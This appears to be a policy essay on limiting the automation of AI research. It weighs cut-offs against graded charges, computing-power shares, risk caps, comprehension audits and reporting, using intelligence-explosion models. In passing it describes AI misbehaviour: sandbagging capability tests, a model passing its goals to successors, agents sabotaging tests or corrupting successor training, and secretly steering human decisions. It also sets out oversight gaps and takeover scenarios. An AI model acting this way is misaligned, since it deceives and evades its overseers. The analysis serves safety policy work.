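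The number would also need frequent revision. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries and finds that the time available to respond to cheating shrinks as computing power grows. In one worked example, the conditions for cooperation hold for 18.9 months, rising to 25.5 months if both countries do matching safety research that each can verify, and to 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring also halves. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but a limit that gives enough warning when countries sign an agreement may not do so two years later.

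### The price of a safety margin

An early limit bans everything between itself and the point where danger begins, and everything in that range is harmless. Suppose danger begins today at training runs of 10²⁷ operations, and the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls by a factor of three each year. Lawmakers might then choose between these limits:

| Ban begins at | Harmless runs banned today | Time until a permitted run could be dangerous |
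|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | 2.1 years |
| 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | 4.2 years |
| 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ | 6.3 years |

Making the limit last about two years longer requires setting it ten times lower. Banning research could reduce the need to lower the limit. If a ban slowed improvements in training methods to a tenth of their present pace, the limit of 10²⁶ would last about 21 years. But lawmakers would then be giving up harmless research instead of harmless training runs. Exceptions for medicine or self-driving cars could save some of the most valuable work. Officials would then have to judge whether each project was safe, though, and a countable limit was supposed to avoid that kind of judgement.

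Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice useful abilities but think the danger of human extinction justifies this. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines a similar treaty, argues that not training dangerous models would cost far less than containing them afterwards. That is a strong argument for banning models that would be dangerous. But a harmless model inside the safety margin would not need containing, so banning it saves nothing unless it would have helped someone build a dangerous one.

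## The proposal to replace one cut-off with graded limits

Under a single cut-off, a company just below the line can do as it likes, while a company just above it has to stop. This gives companies a strong reason to dispute exactly where the line is and to stay just under it. It also leads cautious lawmakers to set the cut-off early and ban much harmless work. A graded limit would start mild and tighten as research became more automated, so no single point would matter so much.

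### Smooth and bumpy laws

Adam Kolber, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, set out the theory behind graded limits in *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014). He asked why legal consequences so often jump when the facts vary smoothly. Under a smooth law, a gradual change in the facts causes a gradual change in the consequences, as with a dimmer switch. Under a bumpy law, as with an ordinary light switch, a change usually has no effect until it crosses a threshold, where the effect is large. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), Kolber gives the example of drug sales near schools in Arkansas. A dealer 999 feet from a school may face ten extra years in prison and a dealer 1,001 feet away none, yet the added sentence is the same at 100 feet as at 900.

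The choice between a single cut-off and graded limits is separate from the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 60 miles an hour is a rule whether the fine is a flat $100 or $10 for each mile an hour over the limit. A driver at 61 pays $100 under the flat fine and $10 under the graded one, while a driver at 90 pays $100 or $300. Lawmakers who choose a bright line for AI research therefore still have to decide how much should change when a company crosses it.

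Smooth laws cause smaller errors when the line is in the wrong place. In most of the United States, accident victims who were even slightly to blame for their own injuries once got nothing, so a jury's choice between 0% and 1% fault could decide whether a victim received $100,000 or $0. Most states now reduce the payment in proportion to fault, so a victim who was 1% at fault gets $99,000. Kolber (2021) argues in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that when officials slightly misplace a line under a smooth law, the result is only slightly wrong. That would be valuable for AI research, where nobody knows the right place for the line.

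Fox and Goldin (2020), in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, find that tax authorities could often replace a sharp line with a sliding scale. The change can be simple. Under the Illinois inheritance tax that Justice Brandeis described, an heir who inherited $10,001 instead of $10,000 ended up $99.04 poorer, because the higher rate of 4% applied to the whole inheritance. If that rate had applied only to the part above $10,000, the heir would have ended up 96 cents richer.

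Kolber does not want every law to be smooth. Police officers need a simple test for when they can arrest someone without a warrant, and he thinks the division between felonies and lesser crimes works well enough. He also accepts that jumps can save courts money, limit officials' discretion and give people clearer notice of what the law requires. Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, shares the ideal of smoothness but describes obstacles to it in legal doctrine and practice.

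### What a charge on automation would do

The simplest graded limit on AI research would be a charge that grows with the share of research a developer automates. The AI Futures Project lists taxes among the possible ways to slow AI research but does not develop the idea, so the example here is invented. Suppose a developer gains 3 from each percentage point of its research that it automates, up to a ceiling above which its AI cannot do the work. The table shows how far three developers with different ceilings would automate.

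| Charge | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 80% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| A flat 100 from 50% upward | 49% | 49% | 90% |
| 2 for each point above 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 4 for each point above 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Under the flat charge, a developer that stops at 49% gains 147. If it goes on to 82%, it gains 246 but pays 100, which leaves 146. At 83%, it would keep 149. Developers with a ceiling between 50% and 82% therefore stop at 49%, while those that can reach 83% or more pay the charge and continue. If the danger is greatest at high levels of automation, the flat charge fails to restrain the most dangerous developers.

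With a charge per point, developers gain nothing special by dropping from 50% to 49%, but how far they go depends on the size of the charge. At 2 per point, a developer keeps 1 from each additional point and continues to its ceiling. At 4 per point, it loses 1 on each and stops at 50%. No constant charge would make these developers stop at 65%, and a regulator who thought a point was worth 3 to them when it was worth 5 would collect a lot of money without slowing anyone down.

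The gain from each further point may diminish, because a developer automates its most rewarding work first. Suppose the value of a point falls steadily from almost 6 for the first to 3 for the fiftieth and nothing for the hundredth. A developer with no ceiling then stops at 83% automation if the charge is 1 per point, 66% if it is 2 and 50% if it is 3. A small mistake in the charge therefore changes the amount of automation moderately instead of making the whole limit collapse.

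One objection to a graded schedule is that it contains lines of its own. The 50% at which the charge begins is as arbitrary as any cut-off, but it matters less than a cut-off would under a ban. In this case, if the charge of 2 per point began at 45% instead, the developer would still stop at 66% and would only pay 10 more. The choice of slope, however, matters a great deal.

Unfortunately, Pistillo and colleagues point out that each further step towards full automation may speed up research by more than the last, because research can go only as fast as its slowest stage. If AI did its share of the work instantly, automating 90% of the work would make research ten times as fast, and automating 95% would make it twenty times as fast.

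In a less dramatic case, suppose the value of each point rises steadily, from almost nothing for the first to 3 for the fiftieth and 6 for the hundredth. With a charge of 4 per point above 50%, a developer loses money on each point from the 51st to the 66th and has to go well beyond that to recover the loss. Developers with ceilings between 51% and 82% therefore stop at 50%, while those with higher ceilings go as far as they can. The companies' behaviour still jumps as it did under the flat charge, even though the law is smooth. To prevent this, the charge per point has to rise faster than the value per point. If the charge were 2.1 for the first point above 50% and rose by 0.1 with each further point, developers able to go beyond about 75% would stop there.

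### Measuring more than one side of a line

Regulators also need more precise measurements to run a schedule than to enforce a cut-off. If the cut-off is 50%, an auditor who knows that a company's work is between 75% and 85% automated can stop measuring. Under a charge of 2 per point above 50%, that company owes between 50 and 70, so the auditor has to keep measuring. Every company above the starting point also has a reason to understate how automated its work is, whereas under a cut-off only those near the line do.

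The errors are smaller, though. If an auditor wrongly places a company at 51% when it is at 49%, the company owes 2 under this schedule and 100 under the flat charge. Regulators therefore choose between a few large mistakes and many small ones. The small ones seem better unless measuring is very expensive or the auditor consistently errs in one direction.

Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, defend all-or-nothing law on deeper grounds. They begin with a sales dispute from 1818, using simplified figures. A buyer paid $5,000 in advance for goods priced at $10,000. The market price then fell to $7,000, and the seller never delivered. The seller offered to return only $2,000, because delivery would have left the buyer $3,000 worse off. The court sided with the buyer, although private bargaining might well have led to a settlement of $3,500.

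Katz and Sandroni think courts avoid such compromises because nobody can rank the cases in the middle. Often no scale exists on which a case could be 60% of the way towards breaking the law, even if a 60% penalty may seem fair for such a case. They borrow an example from Timothy Endicott, who defends vague laws. Seven people shouting outside a government building are more of a crowd than six, but neither group is clearly more or less of a crowd than a thousand people scattered across Hyde Park.

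Automation has the same difficulty. The two laboratories described earlier had each taken 150 of the 300 steps. The first had half its sixty tasks at level 5 and half at level 0, while the second had every task at level 2 or 3. Suppose that people at the first laboratory still make every decision about what to study, and that a third laboratory has handed ten tasks, which make up one complete line of research, entirely to AI and has the other fifty at level 1.

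| Laboratory | Average level | Tasks that AI leads or does alone | Complete lines of research run by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5 | 50% | 0 |
| Second | 2.5 | 0% | 0 |
| Third | 1.7 | 17% | 1 |

The first and second laboratories tie for the highest average level of automation, the first ranks highest by share of tasks, and the third ranks highest if the concern is research without people. A charge based on any one of these scores would be too low for a laboratory that ranks as the most worrying on another.

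This is a strong objection to a single automation score, but it also applies to a cut-off. A ban on laboratories where AI leads 40% of the tasks would cover the first laboratory but not the third. A court can avoid the problem by judging a whole case and answering yes or no, but a regulator who applies a number can't. The difficulty doesn't always make a number unworkable, though. American juries divide fault for an accident into percentages, even though fault also has many aspects.

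Quantities such as hours and computing power each lie on a single scale, even if they measure the danger imperfectly, so a regulator can set graded limits on them without first deciding which laboratory is more automated.

### Shares of computing power

The AI Futures Project, which also devised the nine-month rule, has worked out such a limit. It would require each leading company to use at least 70% of its computing power to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The company would keep earning money. Auditors with wide access to its systems would check how it used its chips, but they would not have to determine how much of the research AI had done.

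Auditors would struggle to separate safety research from research that makes models more capable, since much research does both. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that they check only whether the company publishes its code and results. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay for all of that research and give the benefit to its competitors.

Publication could also make the safety research worse, because a company will not want to test its most advanced secret methods if it has to reveal them. The AI Futures Project suggests starting at about 5%, allowing some approved redactions, and raising the share to 25% once the arrangement works. Its forecasts assume that the published research would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would, so the company would in effect have 10% for making models more capable.

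The customers' share has a loophole too. A company could arrange for a customer to generate training data with its models and send the data back. The AI Futures Project would bar companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data.

Government evaluators would test the companies' internal models and change the shares if progress was too fast or too slow. Raising the customers' share from 70% to 73% would cut the remainder from 5% to 2%. Without such changes, growth in total computing power would soon offset the cut made by a fixed percentage limit. If a company used to spend 60% of its computing power on research, a 5% limit would cut its research computing to a twelfth. But if its total computing power tripled every year, its research computing would return to the original level in about two years and three months.

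The AI Futures Project's main criticism of its own proposal is that a constant share provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when each month is more dangerous and more capable models could help with safety research. Tightening the limit as models become more capable would help, but companies might then train their models to do badly on capability tests. The group thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving a model some extra training on research tasks and checking whether hidden ability appeared.

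This rule can require companies to stop training new models, although some critics worry that a gradual rule never will. Setting the customers' share of computing power at 100% would leave none for training. The AI Futures Project proposes this as a temporary pause, but staff could still make existing models cheaper to run, and companies might stockpile training data for later.

The schedule also needs a starting date. The group is confident that strict limits should apply by the time companies would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to impose strict limits now. An auditor could hardly observe that point directly, because no company has to make that choice. The group therefore recommends trying milder limits immediately, such as a safety share of 5% to 20%.

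### A monthly cap on risk

Computing power is still a proxy for danger, and the AI Futures Project would ideally limit the danger itself. Several outside assessors, each with an employee's level of access, would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The regulator would average their estimates and require the company to keep the average below a maximum, such as 1% per month.

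The company could choose how to comply. It might use a safer training method that needed ten times as much computing power, or withdraw a model that it had caught trying to pass on its own goals to its successor. It could also move faster if it had good evidence that a new model was safe. A limit on computing power gives the company much less reason to do any of this.

The 1% figure comes from an illustration by the AI Futures Project. It assumes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to get from automating all programming to outperforming top experts at virtually every intellectual task, with a 75% chance that AI would irreversibly take over. It also assumes that careful regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The AI Futures Project spreads this risk over three companies and arrives at roughly 1% per company per month. It calls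 this enormously high and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A monthly cap on risk does not limit the total risk. If the risks are independent, three companies that each comply with a cap of 1% a month could still reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months and 60% after 30. Slowing down is meant to lengthen the period, which gives the risk more time to accumulate. A regulator could fix this by adding up each company's monthly risks, as employers do with workers' radiation doses, and stopping the company when it reached a set total, which would give the graded rule a definite end.

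The estimates are a bigger problem. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.8% and 2.3%, the average is 1.1% and the company is over the limit. If the company persuades the most worried assessor to say 1.9%, the average falls below the limit. The AI Futures Project expects companies to apply such pressure and admits that it is hard to build an institution that can resist it. A hostile government could also use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a computing limit that applied equally to everyone. And a company that only had to keep its near-term risk low might neglect safety research with a distant payoff.

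### Pacing that begins at a threshold

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed a conditional approach in response to the AI employees who had called for tools to pace automated research. The government would specify which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks, and at what thresholds. If a company passed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power to other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely, making models safer, or making society better able to withstand their effects.

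This resembles the AI Futures Project's shares, except that nothing happens until the threshold is reached. IFP sees waiting for a threshold as a way for people with different forecasts to agree, and the AI Futures Project sees its nine-month rule in much the same way. IFP also wants near-term policies to be worthwhile even if the danger proves small, and to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage.

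But IFP does not propose a threshold, and it leaves open which activities the government should pace. People could also disagree about whether a company had reached a threshold. In August, Anthropic's tests suggested that AI capabilities had begun to grow faster with its recent Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. A rule based on the speed of progress might have applied under Anthropic's tests but not under Epoch AI's.

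The proposal also leaves the strength of the incentives unspecified. In the invented example, a charge of 2 changed nothing and a charge of 4 stopped everyone, so a promise to "incentivise" a shift could mean anything from no change to a complete stop. IFP expects that paced research might still improve AI much faster than today. Supporters of a ban would see that as a failure, but IFP sees it as an advantage because advanced AI could bring new medicines and economic growth.

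### Limits set by what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues would let a company automate as much as it liked, as long as its staff still understood the work. In the comprehension audits they proposed in October 2026, independent auditors select a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. The auditors question the people responsible for it at short notice, in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. The staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions.

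At least one of them must be able to explain each important aspect of the work. They must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and the process they followed, and know the results well. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that. The auditors look for evidence that somebody understood the work when the company accepted it, so studying it the night before should not be enough.

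The consequences rise in steps. A gap in a less important area leads to a conditional pass and a deadline for fixing it. After a failure, the company must suspend the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until its staff can explain the work. A research unit that fails repeatedly loses the right to release anything and must withdraw systems it has already released.

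Auditors would examine only a sample. If a fraction *f* of a company's projects would fail and the auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When a quarter of the projects would fail, 17 audits detect a failure 99% of the time. When 5% would fail, 17 audits detect one only 58% of the time, and the auditors would need 90 to reach 99%. A small number of audits can therefore reveal a general loss of understanding, but could easily miss one dangerous project that nobody understood. Bodkin and colleagues would have auditors look for warning signs as well as choose projects at random.

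Bodkin and colleagues have some evidence that people are paying less attention. They counted the comments that human reviewers made per thousand lines of code in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the rate fell to 36% of its starting level for code known to involve AI and to 46% for other code. Regular contributors were also submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before. That still leaves more code that nobody has discussed, but it does not prove that the developers failed to understand it.

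This kind of audit avoids the problem of ranking laboratories because the auditors never calculate an automation score. It also gives a clear result in the extreme case, since a laboratory where AI did everything and nobody looked at the work would fail every audit. So would one where an employee signed off work without reading it. The auditors still have to make a difficult judgement about what counts as adequate understanding. One auditor might see a gap as harmless while another sees it as critical, and a laboratory fails if it has a single critical gap.

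No leading company has tried these audits. The auditors would need to be nearly as expert as the researchers, and most people with that expertise already depend on the companies for work or access. The audits also test whether people understand the research, which does not guarantee that it is safe, because a team could fully explain a dangerous experiment.

### Reporting without a limit

Governments could also begin by requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, without limiting the automation. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed preferred this approach. Pistillo and colleagues have drafted a standard for such reports and want the US government's AI standards centre to develop it. Companies would give the automation level for each category of task and identify any line of research in which AI led every task.

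That last requirement deals with the third laboratory in the comparison above, which has a complete research loop that its low average doesn't show. The same might be true of Anthropic's company-wide figure of 26%. Pistillo and colleagues would also have companies report how much computing power AI agents can use without permission and which decisions the company reserves for people.

The standard would test whether human supervision works. Testers would plant faults, such as a hidden weakness in code, and count how many got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security already does something similar by adding fake weapon images to its X-ray screens. Companies would also send deliberately bad proposals to the managers who approve major decisions. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned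 to favour 86% of the time.

They also want to know how long people take to deal with a warning. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. At that rate, reviewers would need nearly two years to read 5,000 serious warnings from a single incident. A company could presumably find more reviewers in an emergency, but a government would know from a lengthening delay that supervision was failing, whatever the automation level.

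Reporting requires no agreement about where danger begins, and it would supply the measurements that any schedule needs. By itself, however, it imposes no charge. It might embarrass a company or prompt the government to act, but a company that gains from automating the next task can report it and carry on.

The reports would also probably change once money depended on them. Anthropic gains little today by rating AI's role in a task as "collaborates" instead of "leads". With a charge of 2 per point above 50%, a company where AI led 70% of the work would save 10 by rating five points of that work one level lower. Outside assessors would therefore need to check the ratings before a government attached any charge to them. Pistillo and colleagues want independent checks from the start and doubt that voluntary ones will be enough, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's review.

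## Whether equal steps in automation have equal effects

Steps in automation that look alike to the people taking them can differ greatly in their effects on the speed of research and on who controls it. The continuum objection depends on the steps between code completion and an autonomous laboratory being interchangeable, so that lawmakers have no more reason to draw a line near one step than near another.

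### The last of the human work

Suppose a research project consists of 100 days of work, one piece after another. People must still do a share *h* of it, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast as they would. The project then takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s* of its original time, so the speed-up is:

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

As the AI gets faster, the time it takes to do its share of the work shrinks towards zero, and the overall speed-up approaches 1/*h* but never exceeds it. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a program will run when they speed up only part of it.

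| Share of the work automated | AI 10 times as fast as people | AI 100 times as fast | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 51% | 1.85 | 2.02 | 2.04 |
| 98% | 8.5 | 34 | 50 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Going from 50% to 51% gives AI one of the 50 days that people still work, which raises the ceiling in the last column by 2%. Going from 98% to 99% gives it one of the last two days, which doubles the ceiling. But if AI is only ten times as fast as people, its own working time matters too, and the step from 98% to 99% speeds research up by about 8%.

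Waiting for people already slows agents down. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that Claude spends around 80% of the time in its sessions waiting for a person. In such a session, doubling Claude's speed would save only 10% of the time, while removing the waits would make the session five times as fast.

A company can also move its staff to the tasks AI cannot do. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that once AI does 95% of the tasks, the remaining 5% could get 20 times as much human effort as today. This increase is the same factor of 1/*h*, though putting 20 times as many people on a task rarely gets it done 20 times as fast.

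Amdahl's law also assumes that a project needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, but researchers may be able to do more of the work that AI has automated and less of the rest. Tadepalli (2026) allows for this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Under the paper's central assumption about how far one kind of work can replace another, halving the human share raises the ceiling on speedup almost sixfold, compared with twofold under Amdahl's law.

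Reaching the ceiling requires enough computing power to run the AI researchers. If a company could run only nine for each human researcher, Tadepalli's model implies that research could go at most ten times as fast, and automating more than 90% of the work would add nothing. Leading companies could probably run more than that. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. With a thousand AI researchers for each human one, the gains would continue until about 99.9% of the work was automated.

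The curve has no sharp bend that lawmakers could point to, because halving the human share of the work from any starting point doubles the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law. But if each of the 300 steps on the automation scale transfers an equal amount of work, halving the human share from 50% to 25% takes 75 steps, while halving it from 2% to 1% takes three.

### When better AI speeds up its own improvement

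Amdahl's law gives the speed of research at a given level of automation. Faster research produces AI systems that are better at research, which may speed it up further. Eth and Davidson ask whether this cycle would continue if AI did all the research and the amount of computer hardware stayed fixed.

They start with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. What happens next depends on how much harder the next doubling is:

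| Papers needed for each doubling | Time for each doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 months | Progress fades |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 months | Progress accelerates |

In the last case the doubling times add up to eight months, so progress in the model becomes infinite by then. Physical limits would prevent that in reality, but AI might improve enormously first.

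Eth and Davidson use *r* for the number of times software doubles in efficiency, or improves by an equivalent amount, when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. In their model, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month and *r* is 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If *r* is 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

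A company does not cross this threshold by automating one more task. The value of *r* depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and it would be much the same just before and just after the last human researcher was replaced. The condition therefore helps to show how dangerous full automation would be, but it does not mark a particular step on the way there.

The effects of crossing *r* = 1 can also be slow to appear. If the first doubling takes a month, software doubles 2.9 times in three months when *r* is 0.95 and 3.1 times when it is 1.05. After 31 months, software has doubled about 21 times when *r* is 0.95, but has grown to infinity when *r* is 1.05. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a similar delay in the wider economy, where feedback just strong enough to cause explosive growth might take many decades to have a visible effect.

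### Estimates of the feedback

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing the past growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson's best guess was between about 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden gave a lower central estimate later that year. Chan and colleagues rely on 2025 estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which have central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. The latest estimates are Tadepalli's, from October 2026.

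| Estimate | What it is based on | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | none given | about 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

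All four central values in the table are above 1, but three of the five ranges include values below it. Chan and colleagues explain why the estimates could be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly during the years they cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more hardware, which would make *r* too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would make *r* too low. Most measure how cheaply companies can train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how cheaply they can run one.

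Tadepalli's estimate deals with that last problem and adds a second condition: AI has to take over new tasks fast enough, as well as get cheaper to run. If AI only gets cheaper, the tasks that still need people limit progress. The same computing power has to cover more tasks if AI takes over new ones without getting cheaper. The estimate for taking over tasks is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, so cost is more likely to be the obstacle. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak.

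In this model, people always do some share of the work. If that share shrinks fast enough, progress can run away before full automation, so a law that applied only from that point could come too late.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also consider laboratories that still employ people. They measure AI capability with an index that combines many tests, and calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the current figure at around 9% and rising. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

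### Computing power, experiments and time

The strongest reason to expect a gentler course is that research includes work AI cannot speed up, such as some experiments, and Amdahl's law applies to that work too. Suppose experiments take 30 of a project's 100 days and nobody can shorten them. If the human part falls from two days to one, the maximum speedup rises from 3.1 to 3.2, whereas without the experiments it would have doubled. Removing people altogether raises it only to 3.3, so the steep stretch at the end of the scale disappears.

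How far this applies to AI depends on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, obtain estimates ranging from easy substitution to almost none. Nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion, according to Chan and colleagues.

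Eth and Davidson reply that experiments also need less computing power as software improves, and that small experiments can be enough. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might also catch design errors before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. These are plausible ways to ease the bottleneck, but Eth and Davidson accept that small experiments may become less informative as the leading models grow.

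Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, of whom 11 mentioned computing power as a possible constraint and five mentioned data. One company researcher expected gradual change, as described earlier, and academics tended to be more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. But another company researcher expected a "bootstrapping level", at which models can judge their own answers well enough that human time stops limiting progress. Reaching that level would be a real break in the continuum, though it would depend on one ability rather than on the number of tasks automated.

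The time each cycle of the feedback loop takes also limits progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that progress cannot become infinite in finite time unless this cycle time shrinks towards zero. Training a leading model can now take three months or more. Even if cycle time has a fixed minimum, progress can still be faster than exponential.

This is a point in favour of the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, which would set a minimum time for each cycle of the loop, wherever the feedback threshold lies. The rule would not guarantee slow progress, because the improvements could still get larger with each generation.

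### Handing over decisions

A step can also matter because of the power it transfers. Pistillo and colleagues divide the work companies hand over to AI into carrying out research, reviewing it and making decisions. In November 2026 they called the handover of decisions "a step change in Loss of Control risk", meaning the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

An agent that only writes code can spoil the code, but people still choose the project and decide whether to use the result. If an agent makes those decisions, it could steer the whole laboratory, for example by favouring model designs that are hard to monitor, approving safety experiments that waste resources, or releasing other agents without the tests that would have shown they were dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues add that reviewers may find hidden aims harder to detect in a broad research decision than in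 a narrow task.

This handover might take very few steps on the automation scale. A manager may need only an afternoon to approve a training run that lasts for months, so handing that decision to AI would barely count toward a limit based on hours of work. The company would have a strong incentive to hand it over, because once AI does nearly everything else, waiting for approval is what slows research down.

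The case for a step change rests on reasoning, since nobody has measured how the risk rises with automation. Pistillo and colleagues themselves weaken that case when they argue that agents doing ordinary research could already sabotage tests or corrupt the training of their successors. A manager who approves a release after reading a misleading AI-written report still has the authority to decide, but the agent that wrote the report has largely determined the decision.

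Choosing research directions is also a matter of degree. An agent may propose ten experiments and let a person pick, or propose one and wait for approval. Who has authority to approve is easier to check, because a company's computer systems either let an agent start a large training run without a person's approval or they don't, and an inspector can look at the permissions. A rule requiring that approval would let a person refuse, though it could not ensure that the person understood the proposal.

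### Choosing a region for the line

If the effects of automation rise steeply at some point, lawmakers have a reason to draw the line before it. Suppose they want research to go at most ten times as fast as people could manage alone. Under Amdahl's law, they could allow AI to do up to 90% of the work. Under Tadepalli's central assumption, they could allow only 59%. If experiments take 30% of the time and nobody can shorten them, research can never go ten times as fast, so this aim requires no limit on automation. Lawmakers can use this calculation to choose a limit that isn't arbitrary, but present evidence leaves a very wide range of possible limits.

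Under Amdahl's law, a limit that tightens each time the human share of the work halves would follow the effect on speed more closely than one that tightens by the same amount for each percentage point automated, which treats the move from 50% to 51% like the move from 98% to 99%. Regulators would then have to measure small human shares accurately, because an auditor who mistook 2% for 1% would overestimate the ceiling on speedup by a factor of two.

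Tadepalli suggests targeting the cost of running AI instead. To rule out an explosion in the model, regulators would have to lower that return to 1. That is a reduction of about 6% from the central estimate of 1.07, or 60% if the return is 2.52, the top of the range.

Lawmakers may not have long to learn which figure is right. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the research that still needed people, though the share could be anywhere from 30% to 73%. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At this pace, the share of research that only people can do would fall from 50% to about 3% in thirteen months.

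A company might also reach a threshold without being able to tell. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the point where improvement starts to amplify itself need not match any particular level of capability, and that growing capability alone does not reveal it. A better sign would be that each gain in research ability produced the next one more effectively than before.

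Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate how many improvements an observer must see to tell acceleration from steady growth. Suppose each improvement makes software 5% better and progress accelerates at their illustrative rate. By their formula, an observer who knew the normal rate and the date of every improvement would need to see about 45 improvements to keep the chance of error at 5%. By then, software would be nine times as good, and about 10 of the 17 months before the runaway point would have passed. Their model is not a forecast, but a real regulator would know much less than this observer.

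A rule about who may approve training runs and releases does not depend on any of these estimates. People at the leading companies still make those decisions, so lawmakers could reserve them for people now, before any company would have to take that authority back from an AI system.

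## Whether a company can tell when it has crossed a line

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written thresholds for AI research into their safety policies. These thresholds are a way to test whether a company with all the data can tell which side of a line it is on, though they are a poor test of whether a legal limit would hold, because nobody outside the companies enforces them. Anthropic has published the most about its attempts to judge whether it has crossed its thresholds.

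### Replacing an entry-level researcher

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists the abilities that oblige the company to take stronger precautions. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI research. A model would reach it if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher or speed up AI development so much that one year brought as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic measured this progress in "effective" training computation, which counts better methods as well as more hardware, and estimated that two average years amounted to roughly a 1,000-fold increase.

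Comparing Claude with a junior colleague is hard, even though Anthropic employs such people and knows what they do. By early 2026 Claude was close to the top score on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer distinguish a very good assistant from a replacement. Anthropic came to rely mainly on asking its staff. When it released Opus 4.5 in late 2025, heavy users reported that the model had doubled their productivity at the median and more than tripled it on average. Those answers described how much faster people worked with the model, which doesn't establish whether it could replace a junior colleague, as this part of the threshold required.

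Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about the next model, Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the questionnaire. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was 1%.

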